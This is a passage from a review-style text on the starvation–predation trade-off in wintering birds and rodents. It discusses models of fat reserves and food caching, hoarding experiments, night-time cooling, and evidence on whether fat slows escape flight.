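|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 g of fat | 6 | 0.62 g | 4.55 |
| 0.22 g | 16 | 0.67 g | 5.54 |
| 0.19 g (baseline) | 30 | 0.70 g | 7.07 |
| 0.17 g | 93 | 0.83 g | 11.09 |
| 0.14 g | 11 | 0.65 g | 1,887 |

The hoard grows fifteenfold as food goes from rich to moderately poor, then collapses when food becomes poorer still. Pravosudov and Lucas do not explain why, but their equations suggest an answer. A 9 g bird burns about 0.73 g of fat overnight. At a yield of 0.17 g it can gain about 1.15 g by foraging all day, which leaves 0.42 g to spare. That is enough to build a hoard, but a bird that falls half a gram behind needs more than a day of constant feeding to catch up, twice as long as at baseline. A hoard is therefore especially valuable at this yield, and the bird gives up nearly all its rest to build one.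 The death rate of 11 per 10,000 is about what hawks alone would cause among birds active all day, so starvation must be rare.

At a yield of 0.14 g, the same bird gains only about 0.5 g by feeding all day, which is less than it needs for the night. Below the break-even yield of about 0.15 g, the bird has no surplus to hide and has to eat what it stored earlier. Almost one bird in five dies each day. Birds have an average of 11 stored items, with a standard deviation of 10, so some still have a fair hoard and others have almost nothing.

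A small hoard can therefore mean that food is plentiful or very scarce, and a researcher cannot tell which without measuring the food supply. Haftorn argued that birds store no food in the hardest part of winter because they cannot find enough, and the last row of the table fits his view. But Pravosudov and Lucas noted that some northern tits do cache in midwinter, so those birds probably have a little food to spare.

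Cold nights also enlarge the hoard. When the night-time temperature fell from −5 °C to −15 °C, the best hoard rose from 30 items to 46, while caching birds' dawn weight hardly changed. Non-caching birds had to carry more fat at both dawn and dusk. Their death rate rose from 8.08 to 11.15 per 10,000, while that of caching birds rose from 7.07 to 8.41.

These hoards are tiny compared with the 50,000 items that a willow tit may hide in a year. The model covers only food that a bird hides in winter and retrieves within about a month, not the stores it builds up in autumn. With a constant half-life of 20 days, only about 31 of 1,000 items hidden in mid-September would remain by Christmas. A bird can tolerate such losses when autumn food is abundant and days are long, so long-term hoards need separate models.

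### When in the day birds fatten and cache

In Pravosudov and Lucas's model, hoarders and non-hoarders both gained weight fastest in the morning, as wild tits do, whenever foraging success varied. They ate early because they had little fat and could not tell whether foraging would go well in the afternoon. Hoarders also cached mainly in the morning and retrieved mainly in the evening, with a small peak of retrieval at dawn, when their fat was lowest.

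Pravosudov and Lucas disagreed with Brodin about why the birds gained weight early in the day. When they replaced their curve of predation risk, which rises slowly at first and then steeply with weight, with a nearly straight line, fat fell by about 1%, caches rose by about 12%, and the daily pattern stayed the same. Brodin had limited his birds to about 20 cached items, and Pravosudov and Lucas found that the shape of the risk curve mattered only when they combined a limit that low with richer food. The rough figures for foraging time help to explain this, because most of the danger of an extra gram comes from the 35 minutes of additional foraging and only about a third from slower escapes. Changing how clumsy a fat bird is therefore has little effect, and the morning weight gain of willow tits is weak evidence about whether fat makes a bird easier to catch.

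They could also reproduce the 1990 prediction, but only by assuming that a bird retrieves cached food 13 times as fast as it finds new food, loses no caches by day, and loses all of them overnight. No cache then lasts until dawn, so the bird has to turn its hoard into body fat before dark. When they made retrieval only twice as fast as foraging and kept the overnight loss, the birds cached nothing. No one had measured how fast wild tits retrieve food, and other modellers had used much lower rates. Total overnight loss is hard to reconcile with evidence that some tits retrieve food up to 48 days after hiding it.

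The models predict a single peak of caching in the morning, at midday or in the evening, depending on the danger of starvation and on how predation changes over the day. Goulart, Gayen and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in *Can optimal caching models predict changes in diurnal feeder use patterns*. They followed 50 black-capped chickadees for six weeks in late summer 2025 at a botanic garden in Alberta. Each bird wore a leg tag that an antenna at the feeder could read, and it took one sunflower seed per visit. They filled eight feeders and recorded 124,507 visits.

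A chickadee needs about 45 seeds a day at that time of year, but the birds averaged 83 visits a day, and one bird made 339 in a single day. Goulart and colleagues used the number of visits to measure how much a bird was caching. On every kind of day, visits peaked around 08:30 and again around 15:00. On days with more visits, birds came more often at all hours, with the largest increase during the midday lull. None of the single-peak models predicts this pattern.

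Individual birds differed from this flat average, however. As they collected more seeds, some added visits in the morning, others at midday and others late in the day. Goulart and colleagues suggest that competition may be responsible, because subordinate birds may come when dominant birds are not at the feeder. In an earlier winter study of the same population, cutting the number of feeders at a site from two to one halved each bird's daily visits. The models all concern a bird deciding alone, so they cannot represent the effects of competition.

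The test is weaker evidence against the models than the mismatch suggests. The researchers did not follow the birds from the feeder, so they could not see which seeds the birds ate and which they hid. The chickadees were also building long-term stores on long, mild days, while the models describe short-term caching, mostly in winter. The study concerned when birds cache, so it did not test the models' predictions about hoard size.

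### Theft, spacing and memory

Pravosudov and Lucas assumed that a bird loses the same share of its caches each day however many it has. In nature, the loss may depend on how close together the caches are, because a thief that finds one searches nearby for more. Wider spacing reduces theft but uses more energy, and two older models differ on the best compromise. Stapanian and Smith (1978) proposed that a hoarder should keep the same density of caches throughout its hoarding area, so the area should grow in a rich year. Clarkson and colleagues (1986) proposed that density should fall with distance from the food source, with the largest seeds going farthest. *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density* compares these ideas using Eurasian red squirrels in a forest of Korean pine in north-east China. Over five autumns, the researchers searched for caches in 10 m by 10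 m squares at fixed distances from the pines.

Cache density fell sharply with distance from the pines, as Clarkson and colleagues expected. The average hoarded seed weighed 0.35 g under the pines and 0.54 g at 60 m or more. In 2007 and 2009, when seeds were scarce, at least two-thirds of the squares 210 m from the pines held caches. In the richer years of 2008 and 2011, the researchers found none beyond 150 m. Density around the squirrels' nest trees did not fall with distance in those richer years, which is closer to what Stapanian and Smith proposed.

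The researchers suggest that a large crop feeds the thieves as well as the hoarders, so dense caches near the pines are safe enough. In a poor year hungry rivals search hard, and the owner gains more from spreading its caches thinly and knowing where they are. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure theft. They also measured the density of caches, not the total a squirrel stored, so the results do not show whether squirrels hoard less when food is poor. If theft does rise with density, each new cache puts the others at greater risk unless the owner uses more ground. This would be another reason for a hoard to stop growing, which Pravosudov and Lucas's model does not include.

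Food that an animal forgets and never finds again is lost to it, just as stolen food is. Tits rely on memory to retrieve the food they store. In his 2025 review, Brodin describes an experiment in which Sherry and colleagues let marsh tits hide sunflower seeds with an opaque cup over one eye. In these birds, each eye sends its signals to the opposite half of the brain. When the cup stayed on the same eye, the birds found their seeds as well as usual. When the researchers moved it to the other eye, the birds did no better than if they had searched at random.

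A good memory may require extra energy because hoarding tits have a larger hippocampus, but only the most specialised hoarders have a much larger one. Species that hoard moderately have 1.17 mm³ of hippocampus per gram of body mass, hardly more than the 1.04 mm³ of species that do not hoard. No one has measured how much energy the larger hippocampus itself uses. If it does use more, the extra amount is presumably about the same whether the bird hides 30 items or 45. This extra energy use could help to explain why great tits do not hoard at all, but it would explain little about how many items a hoarder should hide.

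Modellers also disagree about how much a good memory helps a bird survive. In Pravosudov and Lucas's model, the bird never finds a forgotten seed, so a bird with a longer memory survives better. In models by Brodin and Clark (1997) and Smulders (1998), forgotten seeds stay in the bird's territory and the bird may come across them while foraging, so memory matters little. The benefit of memory probably depends on how often other animals take forgotten seeds before the bird finds them.

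### Fat and caches in desert rodents

Mammals face a similar choice without having to fly. Yeakel, Bhat and Newsome (2019), in *Caching in or falling back at the Sevilleta*, modelled rodents in the New Mexico desert through a year of three 100-day seasons. The model tracks both an animal's fat and its cache. Each day the animal stays at home and eats from its cache or goes out for leaves or seeds. Leaves are common but low in energy, and the animal cannot store them. Seeds contain more energy, and it can carry the surplus home in its cheek pouches.

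Animals lighter than about 50 g relied heavily on leaves even when food was fairly plentiful, so they had little chance to build up a cache. A small animal's reserves run out sooner because, in the model, the fat an animal can carry rises with body mass to the power 1.19 and its energy use only to the power 0.75. An animal ten times as heavy therefore lasts almost three times as long on its fat. The smaller animal is at greater risk of starving if it searches for seeds and finds too few.

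A cache was also more useful to larger animals when the summer rains came at an unpredictable time. Where food was plentiful, a moderate cache could make up for that uncertainty in animals over 50 g. Where food was poor, animals under 100 g would have needed a larger cache than the model allowed.

Most of the common seed-caching rodents at the site weigh 50 g or more and have 4–6% body fat. The non-caching mice weigh 20–35 g and have 8–12% body fat. This difference would be expected if caches replace fat, but the two groups belong to different families and differ in many other ways. The silky pocket mouse, which weighs 8–10 g, caches seeds and also has 8–10% body fat.

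The rodent model cannot explain what limits the size of a hoard, because Yeakel and colleagues fixed the largest possible cache in advance. They also scored each animal partly by how much food it had left in store at the end of the year, so a bigger cache always raised its score. They assumed that body fat does not increase the risk of predation, although they note that it may and leave the question to later work.

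### Spending less at night

A bird can also get through a night on less fat by letting its body cool, which biologists call *nocturnal hypothermia*. A tit of 10–13 g may cool from about 42 °C to 35 °C. It then loses less heat to the air, and its cooler tissues use less energy.

A bird that cools its body at night saves a smaller share of its energy when the air is colder, which is when it needs the saving most. An 11.5 g tit that cools by 8 °C uses 35% less energy overnight when the air is at 20 °C but only 10% less at −20 °C, because even a cooled body must then produce a lot of heat. In hard frost, tits often roost in snow holes or tree cavities, where the warmer surroundings preserve more of the saving.

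In Brodin and colleagues' model of a small tit, which leaves out caching, the chance of surviving the winter rose from 0.13 to 0.71 when the bird could save up to 30% of its night-time energy expenditure by lowering its body temperature. They call this an increase of almost 60%, meaning percentage points, and it makes the bird more than five times as likely to survive. A maximum saving of 15% added about 33 percentage points, while a saving of 5% added little.

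An effect this large depends on how harsh the modelled winter is. Saving 30% of the energy a resting tit burns in a 16-hour night saves about 9 kJ, or a quarter of a gram of fat, which is a third of what the bird gains in a day. Without that saving, the bird has no spare daylight to make up the difference. A survival chance of 0.13 over 100 days means a death rate of about 2% a day, many times higher than in Pravosudov and Lucas's baseline winter. When Brodin and colleagues made food 20–30% more plentiful, their modelled birds stopped cooling at night altogether, even before there was enough food for them to rest by day. Wild blue tits also stop cooling at night when people give them unlimited food.

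The usual explanation for why birds don't cool themselves every night is that a cold bird reacts slowly to a weasel or cat that finds its roost. Tits in deep hypothermia may not move even when someone picks them up. Cooling may also weaken the immune system and disturb sleep, and poor sleep might harm the memory that a hoarder needs to find its food.

*The costs of being cool* (Pravosudov and Lucas, 2000) had already combined fat, food caches and nighttime cooling in one model. In the model, a caching bird decides at dusk whether to cool for the night and save 15% of its energy. It should cool when its fat and its hoard are both low. When nights are colder or food is more variable, cooling is still worthwhile at larger reserves. Birds that always cooled carried less fat at dusk and kept somewhat smaller hoards than birds that never did, so each buffer reduces the need for the others.

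The result depends on how dangerous it is for a bird to be cold at night, which no one had measured. Pravosudov and Lucas assumed that this danger was about a tenth of the danger of foraging by day, or roughly 2.5 deaths per 10,000 birds over an 18-hour night. Every bird cooled every night when they made it ten times smaller, and birds cooled only in more severe conditions when they made it ten times larger. Because real tits cool on some nights and not others, they concluded that the true danger is probably close to their assumed value. That inference holds only if predation, or something else that kills birds at a similar rate, is the reason tits don't cool every night.

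Brodin and colleagues' estimate is for a bird without caches, so it probably overstates how much cooling helps a willow tit, which can meet part of the same shortfall from its hoard. A direct test would compare the night-time body temperatures of hoarders with full and empty caches while keeping their fat the same. When Pravosudov and Lucas published their model in 2000, they knew of no data on how caches affect night cooling.

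## The case that animals follow simple rules or store what they can

The models so far calculate the best amount of fat or size of hoard for a bird, but they do not explain how the bird reaches it. It may store as much as its food supply allows, or it may follow a simple rule. Uncertain food may also make it search harder, so that it fattens without aiming for a particular weight.

### Birds that cannot reach their best weight

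If birds stored as much as they could, cold weather should make them leaner, because a cold bird burns more energy and may find less food, whereas if they store what they are likely to need, it should make them fatter. Gosler, in *Strategy and constraint in the winter fattening response to temperature*, found both effects in one population of wild great tits. He compared 17 years of fat records with the temperature at particular times in the previous 24 hours. Birds were fatter when it had been cold five hours or more before they were measured, which he took to mean that they were adjusting their reserves to the weather. They were leaner when it was cold at the time of measurement, which he took to mean that the cold was keeping them below their best weight. A daily average mixes the two effects, which may be why earlier field studies gave unclear results.

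The link with current temperature weakened over the 17 years, presumably because winters had become milder. These are correlations, and cold afternoons usually follow cold mornings, so the two effects are hard to separate. Still, a bird that only stored what it could find should not be fatter after a cold spell.

Comparing individuals gives a sharper test. If supply sets the limit, poor foragers should be leaner than good ones because they can store less. Under the trade-off, they should be fatter because their next meal is less certain. Cresswell (2003), in *Testing the mass-dependent predation hypothesis*, compared the foraging rates and body masses of wintering blackbirds. According to Anselme, Otto and Güntürkün (2017), in *How unpredictable access to food increases the body fat of small passerines*, his poor foragers gained about 19 g over the winter and his good foragers about 9 g.

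Extra food should also fatten birds considerably if scarcity is all that keeps them lean. Rogers and Heath-Coss (2003), in *Effect of experimentally altered food abundance on fat reserves of wintering birds*, supplied food at some sites over two winters. Most of the seven species they sampled were slightly fatter there than at unfed sites. Hawks attacked at similar rates at fed and unfed sites, and marked birds from the unfed sites did not travel to feeders 0.8 or 1.5 km away. Scarcity could explain the small increase, but so could a version of the trade-off in which severe weather stops birds from feeding on some days. Rogers and Heath-Coss also noted that birds with more food carried less fat in published studies from the tropics and mild maritime regions, which scarcity cannot explain.

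### Body fat as a record of recent food

Many models assume that a bird knows how much food is available, but a wild bird has to estimate this from what it finds. Its finds in any one hour are a poor guide because they depend partly on luck. Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018), in *Trust your gut*, asked how much worse a bird would do if it ignored its past foraging success and relied only on its energy reserves.

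The simulated environment switches at random between good and bad conditions, each lasting 100 time steps on average. In each step, which represents about an hour, the bird chooses how hard to forage. At full effort its chance of finding food is 0.7 in good conditions and 0.3 in bad ones. Each food item holds 5 or 6 units of energy, and the bird burns 1 unit an hour and can store up to 100. A resting bird is safe from predators, but the danger to a foraging bird rises with the square of its effort and also with its fat. The bird has to survive 2,000 steps, which represent a winter of about 100 days.

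Knowing the current conditions helps because getting food is less dangerous in good times. With these figures, a bird breaks even at 26% of full effort in good conditions and at 61% in bad ones, so at the same weight, breaking even is more than five times as dangerous in bad conditions. A bird with perfect knowledge and at least 30 units in store should forage less in bad conditions than in good ones and wait for an improvement. With less than 30 units, it has too little to wait and should forage harder in bad conditions.

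A *Bayesian learner* estimates the chance that conditions are good and uses Bayes's rule to update that estimate on the evidence from each hour. Suppose the estimate is 50% and the bird forages at full effort. If it finds food, the estimate rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15), or 70%. If it finds nothing, the estimate falls to 30%. The bird then allows for the 1% chance that conditions have just changed, which turns 70% into 69.6%, and a second success raises that to 84%. Finding nothing in an hour at half effort is weaker evidence and lowers an estimate of 50% only to 43%.

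Under the simpler strategy, the bird keeps no such record and responds only to its current reserves, which reflect past conditions because they are the sum of its gains and losses. Suppose many birds start with 50 units and forage at half effort for 40 hours. Those in good conditions end with about 87 units on average and those in bad conditions with about 43. Luck typically shifts a bird's total by 12 to 17 units, so fat distinguishes the two groups fairly well. After only ten hours, the gap is 11 units and luck accounts for 6 to 8, so fat is a much poorer guide. Information about past conditions is useful only if conditions tend to last. Here they are the same as they were ten hours earlier about 91% of the time.

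With these values, birds using the reserve-based strategy were almost as likely to survive the winter as Bayesian learners. The difference was 0.04%, or at most 4 birds in 10,000. It stayed below 1% in most of the environments that Higginson and colleagues tried. Even perfect knowledge of current conditions usually improved survival by much less than 5%.

Learning was clearly better than going by fat reserves when good and bad conditions differed greatly and each lasted about 20 hours. Fat changes too slowly to track conditions that switch this often, so a bird that goes by its reserves reacts too late when they turn bad. When conditions changed even faster, the learner could not keep up either.

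No one can yet measure how great a burden the brain needed for Bayesian learning is to an animal. Higginson and colleagues arbitrarily assumed that learning is twice as great a burden as going by reserves. On that assumption, learning was worthwhile where changes were large and fairly frequent, and in some environments where they were small and rare. In environments that were nearly always good or nearly always bad, a bird did best with a fixed guess about conditions. The best fixed guess was always more pessimistic than the truth, because eating too little in bad conditions does more harm than eating too much in good ones.

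The reserve-based strategy is more a way for birds to manage the trade-off between starvation and predation than a rival explanation. Higginson and colleagues used dynamic programming to find its best version, keeping the same dangers and changing only what the bird knows. Birds that go by their reserves should generally carry slightly more fat than birds with perfect knowledge where conditions change slowly, and slightly less where they change quickly.

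Two birds with equal fat but different recent luck in finding food should forage differently if they learn from that experience, and alike if they go only by their reserves. Higginson and colleagues suggest separating the effects of experience and reserves by altering hormones such as ghrelin and leptin, which help to regulate feeding, independently of how much food the animal finds.

Fat may be a poorer record of past feeding in a small tit than in this model. The simulated bird can forage at any hour, and its full store lasts 100 hours. A real tit loses fat overnight, so its weight at dawn probably reflects little more than the previous day or two.

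### Uncertain food and the drive to search

Rats respond more vigorously to a signal that food sometimes follows than to one that food always follows. Anselme and colleagues suggest that the same response explains why starlings and other songbirds often fatten when their food becomes unpredictable. They call this drive, which is separate from hunger, *incentive hope*, though they do not claim that birds hope as people do. They think it works partly through stress hormones, which rise when food is uncertain and increase the release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation.

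One model simulates a bird that travels 5,000 steps across a lawn, looking for insects by cues such as holes in the ground. The safe lawn has 800 food items, each with its own cue. The unpredictable lawn has 200 items with cues and another 200 cues that lead to nothing. The bird's motivation is the sum of its hunger, which falls as it gains fat, and its incentive hope. Hope rises when cues are unreliable, and when food is unevenly spaced and scarcer than a fixed "safe" density. A more motivated bird notices cues from farther away and is more likely to approach them, and the model sets no target weight.

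| Average for ten simulated birds | Safe lawn | Unpredictable lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the bird notices a cue | 2.9 steps | 11.1 steps |
| Chance of approaching a cue it has noticed | 56% | 88% |
| Items eaten | 16.7 | 25.2 |
| Rest periods | 17.9 | 9.5 |
| Fat (5 units at the start) | 4.8 units | 6.9 units |

Incentive hope contributed much more to the extra fat than reduced rest did. When Anselme and colleagues removed rest periods and predators, birds on the unpredictable lawn still had 7.1 units of fat, against 5.7 on the safe one. Birds without incentive hope found only 6.3 items on the poor lawn and lost fat, even though there were no empty cues to mislead them.

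The birds also tended towards a stable weight. On the unpredictable lawn, birds that started with 8 units fell to about 6.5, and those that started with 6 rose to about the same level. Birds that started with 2 reached 3.4 by the end of the run. Someone who only weighed the birds could easily mistake 6.5 units for a target weight.

This result depends heavily on how Anselme and colleagues designed the simulated bird. They set the safe density at 800 items and assumed that the bird could tell how far its lawn fell short, so it has a built-in standard for food, though not for fat. That standard itself needs explaining, and they attribute the drive as a whole to natural selection balancing starvation against predation. The unpredictable lawn had less food, so the comparison mixes scarcity with uncertainty, and scarcity affects hope in the model more than unreliable cues do. When handling prey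 took a lot of effort, birds on the unpredictable lawn ate more but were no longer reliably fatter. The model also failed to reproduce the finding that predators can make well-fed birds fatter by interrupting their meals.

Researchers could test the motivational account against the trade-off on a rich lawn with many misleading cues. A bird there is in little danger of starving, so under the trade-off it should gain little fat. Under the motivational account, incentive hope should still make it search harder, and it would probably gain weight.

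### What makes a coal tit hide a nut

A bird may hoard food without aiming for a particular amount. O'Hagan, Donley and colleagues (2025), in *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, found evidence of this while training seven coal tits for a different task, in which a wrong choice got them a piece of peanut soaked in bitter quinine. The birds finished 71% of the normal pieces they took but only 22% of the bitter ones. They hid the uneaten bitter pieces as readily as the uneaten normal ones.

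A second experiment used larger pieces and six birds. They hid 55% of the bitter pieces they picked up and 66% of the normal ones. Half an hour later they retrieved about a third of each kind, with no sign that they remembered which were bitter, and hid two-thirds of these again. A third experiment used dyed pieces, and the three birds that had learned which colour was bitter never took a bitter piece.

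O'Hagan and colleagues concluded that hoarding is close to automatic once a bird has a food item it does not finish. They propose that the motivation to hoard is always high and competes with the motivation to eat. In autumn, when food is plentiful, a bird soon eats enough and hides the rest. In winter it is usually hungry and eats most of what it finds.

The samples were very small, and the birds did hide more of the good food when the pieces were larger. Bitter nuts are still food, and the birds ate some of them when nothing else was available. Hiding almost anything edible may therefore be a good rule, even if it looks careless.

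Such a rule could limit the size of a hoard without the bird keeping track of how much it has stored. If a tit hides one more item a day than it retrieves, and loses 3.4% of its hoard each day, as in Pravosudov and Lucas's model, the hoard stops growing at about 29 items, when it is also losing one item a day. If the bird hides two more items a day than it retrieves, the hoard stops growing at about 59.

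A bird following the simple rule of hiding whatever it cannot eat should hide more when food becomes more plentiful. In Pravosudov and Lucas's model, however, the best hoard shrank as food rose above its baseline level. O'Hagan and colleagues remark that tits hoard intensely at winter feeders and in years with heavy seed crops, which favours the simple rule. But this is an informal observation, and some of those birds may be building long-term stores, which Pravosudov and Lucas left out of their model.

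In *Energy Management and Foraging Behaviour in Food Hoarding Paridae*, Vinken (2024) tested whether tits hoard less in winter only because they lack food. More than 600 volunteers in Britain and North America reported how often birds ate or hid food from their garden feeders. Hoarding still declined, only slightly later than in wild birds without feeders. Either the feeders did not provide enough food, or the motivation to hoard also weakens in winter, contrary to O'Hagan and colleagues' proposal.

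Vinken also simulated birds that hid food only when they had a surplus and that responded to information about their fat. These birds reproduced the patterns of short-term hoarding and retrieval that researchers see in winter. Pravosudov and Lucas's simulated birds, which behaved optimally, also acted much like wild tits, so we cannot tell from these daily patterns alone which account is right.

Some evidence links hoarding to the hormones that Higginson and colleagues proposed to manipulate. O'Hagan and colleagues cite an experiment in which injections of ghrelin and leptin made coal tits eat and hoard less. In another experiment, on black-capped chickadees, ghrelin affected neither hoarding nor fat.

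### Rules and calculation in a survival game

Researchers can give people a problem whose best solution is known exactly. Korn and Bach (2018), in *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making*, had 49 people play a game about avoiding starvation. Players had up to five energy points and earned money if they still had at least one after five "days". Each day they could wait and lose one point, or forage. Foraging gained up to four points if it succeeded and lost two if it failed. The screen showed the odds, which depended on the day's weather. Korn and Bach calculated the best choice for every situation by working backwards from the fifth day.

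They then compared this optimal policy with ten simpler predictors of the players' choices, such as the player's current energy, the weather and whether the last choice had succeeded. The best single predictor was the chance of success that day, which does not depend on the player's energy or the days remaining. A player who relied on it alone would starve in about 15% of games, and a player who relied on any other simple cue that Korn and Bach considered would do worse.

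The optimal policy still explained some choices that the odds did not, most clearly among the 28 people who played in a brain scanner. The odds and the optimal policy favored opposite choices in about a fifth of these players' decisions. In those cases, players chose about 90 milliseconds faster when they followed the odds than when they followed the optimal policy. Korn and Bach concluded that people rely mainly on the odds, a simple cue, but also work out something close to the optimal policy.

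In the game, the displayed odds predicted players' choices better than their energy did. A bird has no such display and may have to infer the odds from its reserves. The players also faced no predators and risked only a small payment, so the study shows that simple rules and forward planning can operate together, but not that birds combine them in the same way.

### When conditions no longer fit the rule

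A good rule is hard to tell from an exact optimum in the environment where the rule evolved. Higginson and colleagues therefore also simulated birds in environments that changed faster or more slowly than the ones their strategies suited. Birds with perfect knowledge of current conditions then often did worse than birds that learned or based their behaviour on their reserves. These better-informed birds knew whether food was scarce but misjudged how long the scarcity would last.

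The Bayesian learners did best when conditions changed faster than the birds' strategies allowed for. When conditions changed more slowly, birds that used their fat reserves as a guide did better, because their fat had time to reflect the conditions.

A new feeding regime in the laboratory can create the same mismatch. In some experiments, animals did not respond when conditions were changed. Higginson and colleagues point out that such animals may come from environments where responding brings little benefit, for example because food is nearly always plentiful or conditions change too quickly to be worth following.

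## Does carrying fat make an animal easier to catch?

The starvation–predation trade-off depends on fatter animals being at greater risk from predators, either because they escape more slowly (mass-dependent predation) or because they spend longer feeding in the open (the exposure cost). Researchers have looked for this added risk by timing the escapes of light and heavy birds, comparing birds' weights in decades with few and many predators, and frightening birds to see whether they lose weight.

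### Taking off with a heavy load

Predators are less likely to catch prey that is already in the air, so extra weight should matter most at take-off. Kullberg, Jakobsson and Fransson (2000), in *High Migratory Fuel Loads Impair Predator Evasion in Sedge Warblers*, tested this on a Greek island with warblers that had fattened to cross the Sahara. Each bird perched on a twig in a small tent while a cardboard model of a merlin, a small falcon, glided towards it. Fifteen of the 30 birds took off in a straight line. Their *fuel loads*, the mass they had added for the journey, ranged from nothing to 67% of their lean body mass. From the trend across these 15 birds, the researchers estimated that a 60% load makes a warbler 26% slower 60 cm from its perch.

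In 1994 Witter, Cuthill and Bonser fitted starlings with small weights, equal to 10% of body mass according to Walters, Cheng and colleagues in *Too important to tamper with*. The loaded starlings flew as fast as before but climbed at a shallower angle. A bird can give up some speed to climb more steeply, or the reverse, so an experiment that measures only one of them may miss a handicap. Birds may also turn to escape. Thirteen of the sedge warblers darted sideways, almost at right angles to the merlin, and Kullberg and colleagues could not include them in their figures.

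Small birds in winter rarely gain more than 10% of their mass in a day, and the evidence is mixed on whether gains of this size slow their flight. In 1995 Metcalfe and Ure reported that zebra finches, which gain about 7% over the day, climbed 20% more slowly when heavy and took 32% longer to fly a vertical slalom course. Veasey (1999), in *Egg production, flight velocity and predation risk in birds*, objected that these were routine flights, in which a heavy bird might fly slowly to save energy but still be able to escape a hawk at full speed. He startled zebra finches at different times of day and found no link between their mass and their speed.

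Zimmer, Boos and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks*, instead describe Metcalfe and Ure's finches as alarmed. They think the results differ because Metcalfe and Ure flew their birds in a group, while later researchers startled theirs one at a time. Metcalfe supervised Veasey's thesis, so Veasey's account of the flights is probably more reliable.

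| Bird | Extra mass | Effect on flight |
|---|---|---|
| Sedge warbler, migratory fuel | 60% of lean mass | 26% slower, no clear change in angle |
| Blackcap, migratory fuel | 60% of lean mass | 17% slower, angle 32% lower |
| Robin, migratory fuel | 27% of lean mass | same speed, angle 17% lower |
| Starling, added weights | 10% | same speed, shallower angle |
| Zebra finch, flights through the day | 7% | 20% slower climb |
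| Zebra finch, startled | daily gain | no effect on speed |
| Great tit, startled | 7.9%, daily gain | no measurable effect |
| Willow tit, startled | up to about 10%, daily gain | no measurable effect |

### Why a day's fat may not slow a bird

A day's fat may slow a bird, but too little for these experiments to detect. The sedge warblers were about 0.01 m per second slower for each extra 1% of fuel they carried. At that rate, a daily gain of 8% would slow a bird by 0.08 m per second, or roughly 4%. The warblers' speeds ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 m per second, so a small experiment could easily miss the difference.

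Such a difference could still determine whether some attacks succeed. If a bird has to fly 3 m to cover at 2 m per second, slowing by 0.08 m per second adds about 0.06 seconds to the flight. A hawk closing at 10 m per second covers another 60 cm in that time.

Lean birds may also escape at less than full power, which would let them make up for a small load by trying harder, but not for a load of 60%. Yellowhammers and greenfinches seemed to put more effort into their escape flights at dusk, when they were heavy, than at dawn.

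Walters and colleagues found that brown-headed cowbirds, which weigh about 40–50 g, did not fly faster after losing mass. If daily fat does slow birds a little, the lighter birds should have sped up. The researchers cut the food of two groups until the birds had lost an average of 6% or 17% of their mass, and let a third group eat freely. Each bird flew straight up a 2 m chamber before and after the change in diet. The average change in speed was between 0.00 and 0.03 m per second in all three groups.

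Walters and colleagues concluded that losing mass doesn't help a bird escape, but their data support a weaker conclusion. The standard errors were about 0.07 m per second, so the experiment could have missed an improvement of 0.1 m per second. The hungry birds had also lost a lot of lean tissue. The group that lost 17% of its mass lost 3.5 g of lean tissue and 3.6 g of fat, and the other group lost far more lean tissue than fat. If some of this was flight muscle, the birds had less power as well as less weight to lift. Veasey found that the female zebra finches that lost the most muscle while laying eggs slowed down the most, whatever their body mass.

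Gaining mass made some cowbirds slower. Once females had gained more than about 2.8%, they flew worse the more they gained, and the one that gained the most, 14.6%, flew 16.2% worse. Walters and colleagues found no relationship in males. They suggest that fat makes escape harder only in special circumstances that involve large gains, such as migration and egg laying.

There is good evidence that carrying fat makes migrating birds easier to catch. Evidence from birds carrying eggs is harder to interpret because they may be losing muscle as they gain weight. We can infer little about a tit in winter from either case. The flight experiments are consistent with Brodin and colleagues' assumption that a tit can carry up to 1 g of fat, about 9% of the mass of an 11 g bird, without losing agility, but they are too imprecise to confirm it.

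### When the predators disappear and return

Flight tests measure how fat affects a bird's body, but they cannot show whether wild birds treat fat as dangerous. If the birds do, they should become leaner when predators increase, so a change in predator numbers offers a test.

Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins, in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, followed the body mass of British great tits from 1950 onwards. The tits' main predator, the sparrowhawk, became scarce during this period and later recovered, and the tits carried less fat when hawks were common. The researchers concluded that individual birds had adjusted their mass, and rejected the explanation that hawks had simply caught the heaviest tits.

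Individual great tits adjusted their weight, which is indirect evidence that fat birds are easier to catch. It shows that they behave as if fat were more dangerous when hawks are about, and natural selection would favour this behaviour if fat really were more dangerous then. If the hawks had removed the heaviest birds, that would have been direct evidence.

Some British winters were also milder over the same decades, and people probably put out more food in gardens. A steady trend of this kind can explain one change in the tits' mass, but it less easily explains a change that reverses when the hawks return.

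Dunlins, small shorebirds that winter on the Fraser River estuary in British Columbia, were lighter after peregrine falcons became more common there. Monthly surveys in the 1970s recorded only 51 falcons in 416 counts, but numbers rose steadily after the ban on the pesticide DDT. In *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management*, Ydenberg, Dekker and colleagues (2010) compared 1,316 dunlins from the winter of 1978–79 with about 400 from the 1990s. Adjusted for body size, the later birds were 2.4 g lighter on average. Most of the difference was probably fat, since all 14 birds from the 1990s whose fat was measured carried less than the 1970s average.

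Ydenberg and colleagues also tested the link across the seasons. Peregrines are most numerous in October and become rarer through the winter. The two sets of dunlins differed by about 4 g in autumn, but the difference narrowed over the winter and disappeared by late March, when there were almost no falcons. A faulty scale would have produced a difference all winter.

Milder weather is a weaker explanation. January warmed the most of any winter month, by 0.07 °C a year, but the gap was widest in autumn. Rainfall and wind showed no consistent trend.

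The dunlins had also changed what they did at high tide. In the 1970s they rested on the shore, but by the mid-1990s they often flew over the sea for hours, where falcons could not surprise them. In January 2006 Dekker saw this on 15 of 17 days, for an average of 2.8 hours a day. Such long flights burn a lot of energy, so the dunlins may have been lighter because falcons kept them in the air. They may also have shed fat to use less energy on the long flights. Ydenberg and colleagues favor the explanation that being lighter helped the dunlins escape, but they acknowledge that their data are correlations.

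The capture methods also differed. In the 1970s the researchers netted dunlins on mudflats at daytime high tides, and in the 1990s they also caught them in fields at night. This could have affected the weights, but it would not obviously produce a gap that closes by March.

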